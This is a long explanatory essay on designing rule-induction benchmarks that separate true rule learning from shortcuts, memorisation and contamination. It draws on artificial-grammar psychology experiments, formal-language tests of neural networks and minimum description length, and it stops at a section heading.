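# Designing benchmarks for rule induction: telling a found rule from a memorised pattern

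## What counts as finding a rule, and why a high score does not show it

Rule induction is the inference of a general rule from particular examples. A child who hears "walked" and "jumped" and then says "goed" has inferred a rule, as has an astronomer who fits an orbit to a few nights of observations. Psychologists have long tested people for this ability. Computer scientists now test neural networks for it, especially language models, which are trained on large bodies of text to predict the next word. The usual test shows the solver some examples, asks about new cases and counts the right answers. But a solver can answer correctly without having found the rule, and most of the work in designing such a test goes into making that unlikely.

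The generating rule is the procedure that produced the data, and it determines the right answer for inputs the solver has not yet seen. A solver that uses a different formula has still found the rule if the formula gives the same answer on every input. The concern is a solver whose formula matches the generating rule on the items shown but gives different answers on other inputs.

### Any set of examples fits many rules

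Most people continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, because each term doubles the one before. The same five numbers appear when one to five points are marked on a circle, every pair is joined with a straight line, and the regions inside are counted. But six points give at most 31 regions, not 32.

If the lines are drawn one at a time, each new line adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses inside the circle. With n points there are C(n,2) lines, and every four points produce exactly one crossing, so the total is C(n,4) + C(n,2) + 1, where C(n,k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. This holds provided that no three lines meet at one point inside the circle. Six evenly spaced points break that condition and give 30 regions instead of 31. After 31, the sequence continues with 57, 99 and 163 (*A000127* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences). Guy (1988)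 collected 35 such patterns, mostly from number theory and discrete mathematics, that look secure in the first few cases and then fail.

Rules other than doubling and the circle formula also fit the five terms above. Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that a polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points. The simplest polynomial through these five terms is the circle formula, which multiplies out to (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24)/24. Adding any multiple of C(n−1,5) to it leaves the five terms unchanged, because C(n−1,5) equals 0 for the first five values of n. It equals 1 for the sixth, so adding it 969 times makes the sixth term 1,000. Adding it once makes the sixth term 32, as under doubling, and the seventh 63.

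| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Regions of the circle | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 57 |
| Circle formula plus C(n−1,5) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 63 |

So a solver that answers 32 has not shown that it is doubling. Adding more terms would not solve this problem, because the same trick works for a sequence of any length.

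### Preferring the shortest rule

The usual tie-breaker is simplicity, which can be measured by description length, the number of symbols or bits needed to write down a rule and its exceptions. Grünwald's example is a string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 throughout, which a one-line program can print. The results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly have no such program, and their shortest description is more or less the list itself. When a rule fits the data imperfectly, one adds the length of the rule to the length of the data as encoded with the rule's help, and picks the rule with the smallest sum. A straight line through scattered points takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to encode, while a polynomial that hits every point leaves no errors but needs many bits for its coefficients.

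By this measure, "start at 1 and keep doubling" beats the circle formula on the first five terms, at least in English or ordinary algebra. The circle formula wins in a language that can express only polynomials, because it is a polynomial of degree four and the doubling rule cannot be written as a polynomial.

A theorem guarantees that the length of the shortest program for a piece of data, its Kolmogorov complexity, differs between any two general-purpose programming languages by at most a constant, however long the data. The constant hardly matters with a million observations, but with five it can outweigh everything else, so Grünwald warns that for small samples the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a row of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros for ever is shorter than one that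 prints ten zeros and then ones. But one can design a language whose basic operations make the second program shorter, and a predictor that favours short programs in that language will expect a 1 next. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in 1955 with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed, so that every emerald observed so far is both green and grue.

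*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends the approach, grants that one can always pick a reference machine that predicts any chosen continuation of a short sequence. It argues that the effect fades as the sequence grows, and shrinks further if one first feeds the machine what is already known about the world. Neth replies that this convergence holds for an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and that the approximations a computer can run do not always converge. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that simplicity contributes to the ideal predictor's reliability at all. The predictor is provably reliable because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very wide class, whether or not one describes the weights in terms of short programs.

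Tests of rule induction are especially prone to this problem because many show only a handful of examples. Their designers assume that the solver will find the same rules simple as they do. That is reasonable for people who learned arithmetic in similar schools but less safe for a neural network, and some wrong answers will occur because the assumption is false.

In *A2RBench*, a benchmark whose rules a language model writes as computer code, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) note that several rules fit the examples [1,2] → [2,4] and [3,4] → [6,8], and they treat the simplest, "double each element", as the correct one. They also require every rule to come with a second function that undoes it, and they prove that a task which passes this check has a unique solution. The proof guarantees one output per input once the rule is given, but more than one rule can still fit the examples. For instance,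 "double each element, and reverse the list if the original numbers add up to more than 10" also fits both examples and is also reversible, yet it turns [5,6] into [12,10] instead of [10,12].

### Shortcuts, recall and contamination

Even when everyone agrees on the intended rule, a solver may be using a shortcut, meaning a regularity other than the generating rule that gives right answers on the items shown. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort these pictures correctly by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to that of random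 guessing when the researchers removed the link between position and category.

The usual safeguard in machine learning would have missed this. Researchers test a model on held-out items, which are kept out of the training data, and they usually choose these by splitting one collection at random. This detects a model that has only memorised its training pictures, but not one that uses a shortcut present throughout the collection, because the held-out moons are in the same corners as the others. Detecting such a shortcut requires out-of-distribution items, which are held-out items that differ systematically from the training data, for instance by being longer or using new symbols. They must also differ in a way that makes the shortcut fail. Varying the size of the stars and moons would expose a model that counts pixels, but not one that relies on position.

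Memorisation is a cruder route to a right answer. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses a strict test for verbatim memorisation, which gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it reproduces the rest exactly. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, add that this kind of recall typically survives only small changes of wording. They distinguish it from learned association between words, which survives paraphrase. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks where Sammy might go to be "where the people were". A model can pick "populated areas" because it associates the words, without having met the question before or working anything out.

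Such local statistics can account for much of the variation in a language model's predictions. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of language models in training and compared the probability each gave to a word with three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. Together these accounted for up to 98% of the variance. The test sentences were absent from the training data, so recall of whole sentences cannot explain the result. But the models may still have learned rules of grammar. Common word sequences are mostly grammatical, so the predictions of a model that had learned the grammar perfectly would also correlate with these quantities. Ordinary text contains few sentences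 where grammar and local statistics lead to different predictions, so a test that separates the two needs specially constructed sentences.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or many items very like them, in a model's training data. It makes it hard to know what a model has not seen. Developers try to delete training text that overlaps with known tests, but reworded test items can get through. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of the training text of Olmo 3, a language model whose data are public. They looked for passages that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, and found at least one for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces, both sets of programming problems. No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

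They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training set. With duplicates at 4 items in 10,000, the rate they estimate for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related test, TrueDetective, stayed flat, so they concluded that the model had learned something specific to MuSR. That comparison is weak, because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective anyway. Even without it, the rise on the unseen half is a reason to doubt that success on held-out items proves a general ability.

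### Diagnostic items

A better test item is a diagnostic item, on which the generating rule and a named shortcut give different answers. With the circle rule and the doubling shortcut, five points make an ordinary item because both give 16, while six points make a diagnostic item because the answers differ. Geirhos and colleagues recommend pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image networks of the time labelled an elephant. In artificial grammar experiments, a diagnostic item is a string that breaks the grammar but keeps familiar fragments.

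By Bayes's rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the solver has found the rule by the chance that a rule-finder would pass, divided by the chance that a shortcut-user would. If a rule-finder passes an ordinary item 95% of the time, allowing for slips, and a shortcut-user passes it 60% of the time, one pass multiplies the odds by 95/60, or about 1.6. If the solver was equally likely to be either beforehand, the probability that it has found the rule rises from 50% to 61%. If a rule-finder still passes a diagnostic item 95% of the time but a shortcut-user passes it only 5% of the time, one pass multiplies the odds by 19 and raises the probability from 50% to 95%.

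Even many ordinary items may not do the same job, because items written by one person or produced by one program tend to share their shortcuts. If each item were an independent chance for the shortcut to fail, seven passes at 1.6 each would multiply the odds by about 25, and twenty by nearly 10,000. But suppose the 60% is the chance that the shortcut holds throughout the test. The first pass is then evidence that it does hold, and after that the shortcut-user passes as often as the rule-finder. Each further pass multiplies the odds by 95/95, or 1, so twenty right answers change the odds no more than one does.

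A diagnostic item is designed to separate the rule only from the named shortcut, and the factor of 19 applies only to that comparison. If a different shortcut passes the same item 90% of the time, the factor is 95/90, and the item barely distinguishes that shortcut from the rule. For example, placing stars and moons in random positions exposes a network that relies on position, but not one that counts pixels. An item is also more useful if the shortcut leads to a specific wrong answer. A solver that guesses among four choices passes 25% of the time, which lowers the factor from 19 to 3.8. An answer of 32 for the six-point circle, however, is strong evidence that the solver is doubling.

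### Finding a rule and applying it

A false pass is a right answer from a system that has not found the rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) notes that models sometimes describe each example separately, with no common principle, and that these descriptions can still produce the correct output by coincidence. A false fail is a wrong answer from a system that has found the rule but could not apply or express it. For example, someone who knows the circle formula but adds 15 + 15 + 1 wrongly would be a false fail.

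False fails are possible because nearly every test requires both induction, which is finding a rule from examples, and deduction, which is applying a stated rule to a new case. The harder the deduction, the weaker the evidence a failure gives that the solver has not found the rule. In the calculation above, failing a diagnostic item divides the odds that the solver has found the rule by 19. If the deduction is so laborious that even a solver who has found the rule gets it right only half the time, a failure roughly halves those odds, while a pass still multiplies them by 10.

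One remedy is to ask for a stated rule, in words or in a formal language, as well as an answer, and to mark the two separately. In *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning* (2026), which deals with learning from a few worked examples in the prompt, a language model compares the solver's rule with an expert's and is instructed to ignore errors in the final calculation. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, scores the solver's explanation from 0 to 2 and separately measures how efficiently the solver plays. A language model also marks these explanations, and on a sample of 99 it agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Ma and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of 14 models by cause. Failure to find the rule was the most common cause in every model, ahead of mistakes in applying it. They also divided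 the right answers into those that came from the simplest rule, those that came from a needlessly complicated or narrow one, and those with no valid general rule behind them. Many of the right answers fell into the last two groups.

*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) found that the accuracy of models' stated rules correlated closely with the accuracy of their answers on two benchmarks. Answers alone may therefore often be enough to rank models. But individual items can still be marked wrongly when the averages agree. If a model has ten false passes and ten false fails in a hundred items, the errors cancel out and it gets the same score as if every item had been marked correctly.

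## Artificial grammars: broken strings for people, long strings for networks

An artificial grammar is a small set of rules, invented for an experiment, that determines which strings of letters are well formed. The experimenter knows exactly which rules generated the strings, and nobody else can know them beforehand because they are arbitrary. Psychologists have used artificial grammars since the 1960s to study what people learn from examples, and computer scientists now use similar ones to study neural networks. Most of the dispute in both fields has been about which strings the test should contain.

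### A grammar and its broken strings

In a finite-state grammar, one builds a string by moving between a fixed number of positions and writing down a letter at each move. The grammar below comes from the psychologist Arthur Reber's laboratory. Perruchet and Pacteau used it in *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (1990) to challenge his conclusions. The grammar can be written as a table of what may come next.

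| Position | Letters that may come next | May the string stop here? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M (go to 1), V (go to 2) | No |
| 1 | T (stay at 1), V (go to 3) | No |
| 2 | X (go to 4) | No |
| 3 | R (go to 2), T (end of string) | Yes |
| 4 | T (go to 1), V (go to 3), R (go to 5), M (end of string) | Yes |
| 5 | R (stay at 5), M (end of string) | Yes |

Writing M, T, T and V leads to position 3, where the string may stop, so MTTV is a good string. MVT and VXVRX are also good. Changing a letter in a good string can break it. Changing the last letter of MVT to M gives MVM, which is broken because M never follows V in this grammar. Changing it to X gives MVX, which is also broken, but less visibly, because X does follow V when V is the first letter.

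Reber (1967), in *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars*, asked people to memorise strings from a grammar of this kind without telling them that there was one. With practice they memorised new strings more easily than a comparison group given random strings. In a second experiment, Reber waited until people had memorised the strings to tell them that the strings followed rules, then asked them to sort new strings into good and broken. They did clearly better than guessing but could not say what the rules were. Reber concluded that they had learned the grammar's structure unconsciously, and called this implicit learning.

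Reber (1969) then changed the letters partway through. After memorising several lists, people memorised a new list as well as before if it followed the same grammar in different letters. They did worse when the grammar changed. This seemed to show that they had learned something about the structure that did not depend on the letters.

### Letter pairs

Perruchet and Pacteau proposed a simpler explanation for the sorting results: people remember which letters can stand next to each other. The grammar above allows only 14 of the 25 possible pairs: MT, MV, TT, TV, VR, VT, VX, XM, XR, XT, XV, RM, RR and RX. Suppose someone knows these pairs and accepts any string that starts with M or V and contains no other pairs.

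| String | Pairs in it | Verdict from pairs | Under the grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTTV | MT, TT, TV | Accept | Good |
| VXVT | VX, XV, VT | Accept | Good |
| MXVT | **MX**, XV, VT | Reject | Broken |
| VXXV | VX, **XX**, XV | Reject | Broken |
| MVX | MV, VX | Accept | Broken |

This pair-checker ignores position, yet few broken strings expose it. The five letters can form 15,625 six-letter strings. The grammar allows 18 of them, and the pair-checker accepts 284, including all 18. It therefore rejects more than 98% of the broken strings, and a tester picking broken strings at random would need about 59, on average, to find one that it wrongly accepts. The test that psychologists had been using had 25 good strings and 25 broken ones. A perfect pair-checker would misjudge only one of the fifty, VRRRM.

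In their first experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau gave two groups of students 20 good strings to study for ten minutes. A third group studied only a list of letter pairs cut from those strings. All three groups then took the standard test. The third group had no way to judge strings that were broken at the first letter. With those strings excluded, the students who had studied strings got 59.3% right and those who had studied pairs got 61.0%. So knowledge of pairs is enough to produce the usual score. The result does not show that the first two groups used pairs, and the comparison was slightly uneven because the third group had been told that half of the test strings contained only pairs from their list.

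The second experiment is more informative because everyone studied whole strings and only the test changed. The test had 24 good strings, 24 with a forbidden pair, and 24 in which every pair was allowed but one was in the wrong place, as in MVX. The score was the percentage of broken strings people rejected minus the percentage of good ones, so guessing gives zero. People scored 19.6 on strings with a forbidden pair and 7.0 on those with a misplaced pair. Controls who had studied scrambled strings scored about zero on both. People had therefore learned a little about position, but much of what they learned concerned the start of the string. They scored 14.0 when the misplaced pair came first and 5.5 when it came later.

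In a third experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau asked other students which of the 25 pairs they recognised. They then simulated a person who rejects any string containing an unrecognised pair, and the simulated scores came close to the real ones (18.9 against 17.2 on the standard test). The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because they adjusted the threshold for "unrecognised" for each student so that the simulation would reject a realistic number of strings.

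Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgements about isolated parts of strings could account for how well they classified whole strings, but the rules they stated could not. A test that scored only the stated rules would have underestimated what these people knew.

### Balancing the fragments

Good strings may contain more familiar fragments than broken ones, but a tester can choose test strings that avoid this. Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition*, did so with a measure called chunk strength. It is the average number of times that each pair and triple of adjacent letters in a test string appeared in the training strings. The string XXVXJ, for example, has four pairs and three triples.

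They wrote 32 test strings for a different grammar, half of them good and half broken, with nearly the same mean chunk strength in each half (7.2 and 7.0). Some broken strings looked very familiar. XXV, for example, had the highest chunk strength in the test (12.3) because many training strings contain it, but the grammar does not let a string stop there. The good string VTV had a chunk strength of only 5.0. The table shows how often 18 ordinary adults accepted each type of string, with the figures for 11 patients with amnesia in brackets.

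| | Good strings | Broken strings |
|---|---|---|
| High chunk strength | 64.6% (61.4%) | 54.9% (56.8%) |
| Low chunk strength | 62.5% (63.7%) | 28.1% (30.7%) |

If people had relied on chunk strength alone, the two figures in each row would be about equal. In the bottom row they are more than 30 points apart, so people were also using something else, which Knowlton and Squire took to be knowledge of the rules.

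Because chunk strength is an average, a string with one pair that never occurred in training and several very common ones can score as high as a good string, even though the pair-checker described above would reject it. Knowlton and Squire therefore also separated the broken strings by type of error. When chunk strength was high and the only fault was a fragment in the wrong place, ordinary adults accepted 60.0% of the broken strings, almost as many as the good ones. When chunk strength was low, they accepted 41.7% of the strings with a misplaced fragment and 62.5% of the good ones. That difference is the best evidence in the experiment for knowledge beyond pairs and triples, but it is not clean evidence of rules. One of the low-strength broken strings, TVJ, starts with a letter that no training string starts with, and opening letters are among the easiest things to notice. Knowlton and Squire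 acknowledged that longer or especially noticeable fragments might also explain their result.

Patients with amnesia sorted whole strings about as well as ordinary adults. In a separate experiment, however, such patients were worse at recognising which pairs and triples had been in the training strings (57.7% against 67.4%). This matters for measuring such knowledge, because the patients could not report what they used to sort the strings as a memory.

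Later experiments adopted the four-way design, such as the one in *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* (2018), which sets a rule about inverted sequences against familiar chunks. Researchers agree less about the baseline. Untrained people do not always score 50%, because some strings look more regular than others. Rolf Reber and Perruchet (2003), in *The Use of Control Groups in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that untrained controls relied on such features while trained people did not, and concluded that subtracting one group's score from the other's is unsound. Dienes and Altmann replied that a difference between the groups is still evidence of learning, whatever each group relied on. The choice of baseline matters a good deal when effects are about ten points above chance.

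### New letters for people

Knowing particular letter pairs should not help when the test uses new letters, so experiments like Reber's of 1969 became much of the evidence for rule learning. In a similar experiment by Knowlton and Squire, ordinary adults sorted 59.9% and 65.5% of strings correctly in two rounds when the letters stayed the same, and 56.1% and 60.7% when they changed. The patients scored a few points lower throughout. Scores with new letters were reliably above 50% but reliably below those with the old letters, which suggests that people had learned both letters and something more abstract.

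People can have this more abstract knowledge without knowing the grammar. If M, T and V become B, C and F, then MTTV becomes BCCF. Someone who remembers MTTV can accept BCCF because both strings have a double letter in the middle. Knowlton and Squire thought people most likely learn a few facts about where letters repeat or alternate.

In *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, a reply to critics, Perruchet and Pacteau (1991) accepted that people can abstract, but pointed out that they may do so during the test, by deliberately comparing new strings with ones they remember. Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, showed that simple models can also produce transfer by storing only fragments and matching old letters to new ones at test time. They added that effects this small are hard to interpret at all. A score a few points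 above chance on new letters therefore rules out the use of raw pair counts, but doesn't show whether people induced a rule in training or compared patterns later.

### Infants and three-syllable patterns

In a famous experiment with new symbols, Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999, *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*) played each infant two minutes of three-syllable "sentences". Some heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The test sentences, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", used only new syllables, so the infants could not tell the two patterns apart by counting which syllable had followed which in training. Almost all the infants looked longer towards the loudspeaker when the sentence broke the pattern they had heard.

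An infant could still have told ABB from ABA just by noticing whether any syllable came twice in a row, which happens only in ABB. Marcus and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with AAB and ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, and the infants still told them apart. They argued that infants represent something like an algebraic rule with variables ("the third item is the same as the second"). They also reported that a standard recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward, failed the same test. Each syllable has its own input unit in such a network, and the network learns nothing about units that are never used in training.

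Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, replied within months. Seidenberg and Elman (1999) first trained a network to detect whether each syllable was the same as the one before, and then found that it could distinguish the patterns in new syllables. Marcus objected that the teaching signal already contained the rule, because something outside the network had to decide what counted as "the same". Altmann and Dienes (1999) used a network that kept what it had learned about sequences and adjusted only its coding of syllables during the test, and reported that it behaved like the infants. As in the earlier argument about adults, the link between old and new symbols arises at test time. The replies weakened the claim that only a system with explicit variables could pass, but each network had some added means of comparing items, either from its earlier training or in its structure.

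The infants' result has since become less certain. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2019), in *The Profile of Abstract Rule Learning in Infancy*, pooled 63 experiments on 1,318 infants and found that infants were most likely to learn such patterns from stimuli that mean something to them, such as speech. Geambasu and colleagues (2023) then repeated the original experiment with its original recordings in four laboratories. Their 96 infants looked equally long at sentences that kept the pattern and sentences that broke it. This could be a false fail, because looking time is an indirect measure and infants who know a pattern may still look equally long at both. But the replication tested six times as many infants as any one of the original experiments, so its failure makes the 1999 study weak support for any theory of how infants learn.

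### Counting, and the lookup table

Finite-state grammars have a limited number of positions, so they can keep track of only a limited number of facts. Human languages and programming languages require more memory because they allow structures inside structures, where something opened early has to be closed later. Poletiek (2002), in *Implicit Learning of a Recursive Rule in an Artificial Grammar*, added a rule of this kind to Reber's grammar. People learned to recognise the strings, but apparently more by spotting chunks than by inducing the rule. People can do much better with visual patterns. In *Artificial Grammar Learning Capabilities in an Abstract Visual Task* (2018), participants saw rows of tiles in which the second half mirrored the first, then accepted 90.7% of new mirror patterns and only 19.5% of broken ones.

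Computer scientists prefer an even simpler language that needs the same kind of memory. The language, written aⁿbⁿ, contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. A device that reads such a string from left to right has to count the a's, and no device with a fixed number of positions can do this for every n.

This language shows why a test needs longer strings. A lookup table that lists every good string up to n = 20 correctly classifies all strings of up to 40 letters, including broken ones such as aaabb, yet it contains no rule. Testing it on a random sample of held-out items would not reveal this, because there is only one good string for each n, and the short ones that appear most often in training will appear in the test too. The table fails at n = 21. A larger table would work for somewhat longer strings, but its size grows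 quickly. Listing the strings up to n takes n(n+1) letters, which is 420 for n = 20 and just over a million for n = 1,000, whereas the instruction "write some a's, then as many b's" stays the same length.

A network can also end up somewhere between memorising a table and learning the rule. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells that can act as counters, on strings up to n = 100, and it remained correct up to n = 256. It had not just memorised a list, since it was correct on strings longer than those in training, but its counting eventually failed, so it had not learned the rule either. A test that stopped at n = 200 would have missed that failure.

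People and networks get very different amounts of evidence in these tests. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* (2020) notes that people typically see a few dozen strings, while researchers had trained the networks on large datasets that sometimes overlapped with the test. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) addresses this concern with a benchmark that scores networks higher for handling unseen strings well and lower for needing more training data. Its languages include aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and languages of balanced brackets. The benchmark scores predictions only where the correct answer is certain. In aⁿbⁿ, a network can't know whether another a will follow, but the first b determines the rest of the string, including where it ends.

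The largest study of that period was *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory needed to recognise them. Regular languages need a fixed amount of memory. Context-free ones, such as aⁿbⁿ, need a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. Context-sensitive ones, such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ, need more flexible storage. The researchers trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, using sequences of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on sequences of up to 500. LSTMs solved regular tasks and some that require counting. Only networks with an added stack or tape succeeded on context-free and context-sensitive tasks. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, did badly on most tasks, though they often fitted the training data perfectly.

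Some of these failures had a cause unrelated to rule induction. A transformer gets a code for each symbol's position, and the codes for positions beyond 40 had never occurred in training. Ruoss and colleagues (2023) drew the position codes at random from a much larger range during training, which raised accuracy on longer sequences by an average of 12 percentage points across the same 15 tasks. The original test could not show whether a solver failed on longer strings because it had not learned the rule or because something else about them was unfamiliar.

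### When the training objective prefers the wrong network

Under the usual training objectives, an LSTM that counts correctly on aⁿbⁿ does not get the best score. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) showed this in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning Using Minimum Description Length* by constructing such a network by hand and comparing its score with those of trained networks. Failure on long strings is often blamed on the training procedure for not finding the best solution, but this explanation wrongly assumes, at least for aⁿbⁿ, that the correct solution scores best.

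A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose the training strings come from a process that writes a's and, after each one, has a 30% chance of switching to b's. Suppose also that the longest training string has 20 a's and occurs once. After the twentieth a, a network that has learned the rule gives b a probability of 30%. The usual objective penalises a network more the lower the probability it gave to each symbol that occurs, and here the penalty is log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.74 bits. A network that has memorised 20 as the maximum predicts b with certainty and gets no penalty. If the two networks agree everywhere else, the memoriser scores better, although it gives the string with 21 a's zero probability.

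Researchers commonly try to prevent memorisation by penalising large weights (the adjustable numbers in a network), switching off random parts of the network during training, or stopping training early. None of these methods made the correct network the optimum. Penalising large weights can even count against the correct network, because an LSTM needs large weights to switch its memory cells fully on or off.

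Description length did favour the correct network. Here the network takes the place of the rule, so its connections and the exact value of each weight count towards the total. In the example, memorising the limit of 20 saves 1.74 bits on the data, but the extra connections or more precise weights it requires add more than 1.74 bits. If the training set contained many strings that stopped at exactly 20, the saving would grow until it exceeded the added bits, and it would then also be reasonable to believe that the limit was 20.

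An earlier paper by Lan, Geyer and colleagues, *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), used this objective to produce networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and addition. The networks were so small that the researchers could read how they worked and prove that several were correct for inputs of any length. Testing cannot prove this, since a large enough lookup table passes any finite set of strings. However, the number of bits in a network changes in jumps, so gradient descent, which improves a network through many tiny adjustments, cannot minimise it directly. Lan and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search, which is practical for a handful of units but not for a large language model. The measure also depends on how one chooses to write networks down, as it did for number sequences.

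Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison by starting from networks that were already perfect. Further training with standard penalties, or with none, moved them away from the perfect solution, while the description-length objective kept them there. This is strong evidence that the objective, and not just the difficulty of the search, is at fault. (Other experiments plant errors in the training data on purpose, to see whether a network learns the rule or the errors.)

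### Length tests in 2025

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that, under an idealised form of training, transformers extend to longer inputs any rule that can be written in a certain restricted programming language based on counting. These rules include deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, but apparently not deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even, or copying a string that contains repeats. In their experiments, real transformers mostly succeeded and failed where the theory predicted. A transformer may therefore fail a length test because its design can't easily represent the rule, whatever examples it was trained on.

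The choice of broken strings is also an issue again. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) point out that most earlier studies trained networks to predict the next symbol or transform a sequence, while the theory is about accepting or rejecting whole strings. They trained networks to accept or reject whole strings, and made some of the broken ones by making a few small edits to good strings, much as in the psychology experiments. In their experiments, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs often beat transformers.

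Other researchers have made transformers handle much longer inputs by changing the training. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Cai and colleagues had a model solve problems slightly longer than those it had trained on, added its solutions to the training data, and repeated the process. A model that began with 10-digit addition reached 100 digits. Its ability did improve, but by the last round it had trained on numbers nearly as long as those in the test, so 100-digit sums were no longer out of distribution as they had been at the start. Interpreting a length test therefore requires knowing the longest input in the training data, which outsiders usually do not know for commercial language models.

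### RELIC: the grammar in the prompt

A language model can also be tested on a grammar it wasn't trained on. *RELIC* (2026), by Petty, Hu and colleagues, gives the model the complete grammar in the prompt, followed by a string, and asks whether the grammar generates the string. InductionBench, by contrast, gives examples and asks for the rule. Because RELIC supplies the rule, it measures how well a model applies it. Mistakes in applying a rule produce false fails in an induction test, since a model can find the rule and still answer wrongly.

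The grammars are context-free. In a small example, S can become A B, A can become C D, B can become E F, and C, D, E and F each stand for one word: t43, t51, t66 and t72. The string "t43 t51 t66 t72" is then valid, and swapping its first two words makes it invalid. A program generates the real grammars at random, with up to 500 rules of each type and strings of up to 50 words, so a model is extremely unlikely to have encountered any of them before. Solving an item requires finding a way to build the whole string from S or showing that there is none. With standard methods, the work grows with the number of rules and the cube of the string's length, so a 50-word string takes about a thousand times as much work as a 5-word one.

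Petty and colleagues tested eight models, and ran OpenAI's in April and May 2025. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, got 70.4%, o4-mini got 59.2% and GPT-4.1 got 53.9%. Three small open models scored slightly below 50%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but accuracy fell steeply at a string length somewhere between 5 and 15 words and was close to chance for the largest grammars. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

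On short strings, the GPT-4.1 models usually tried to derive the string from the rules. As strings got longer, the models wrote less and began to guess from features such as length. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". They had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning and checked a sample of its classifications against human judgements. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini is hidden, so the only evidence that they do the same is that the amount of reasoning rises and then falls in the same way.

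They also left example strings out of the prompt. With examples, a model could score well by noticing which words tend to occur together in good strings and not in broken ones. This is the pair-checker that Perruchet and Pacteau described 36 years earlier. A model could still reject many of the broken strings in the published test, which are random sequences of words, by finding two neighbours that the grammar never puts together. The software can also make broken strings by minimally changing good ones, and Petty and colleagues recommend these for stronger models.

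RELIC shows that some failures on induction tests are weak evidence that a model missed the rule. Even with the grammar in its prompt, o3 judged only about 70% of strings correctly. Suppose a model has to work out a grammar of this kind from examples, and that it would also score 70% if it found the grammar and 50%, by guessing, if it learned nothing. One wrong answer then multiplies the odds that it found the grammar by 30/50, or 0.6, and one right answer multiplies them by 70/50, or 1.4, which are both small changes. A better design would test the model on the same strings twice, once with the grammar in the prompt and once with only examples, and use the difference in scores to measure how much accuracy the model loses when it has to find the rule itself.

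## Planted errors in training data and examples

Artificial grammar tests include broken strings that a solver should reject. An experimenter can also plant errors in the material the solver learns from and check whether the solver repeats them. If it does, it must be recalling the material, because following the rule would not produce the error.

### Recall and reconstruction

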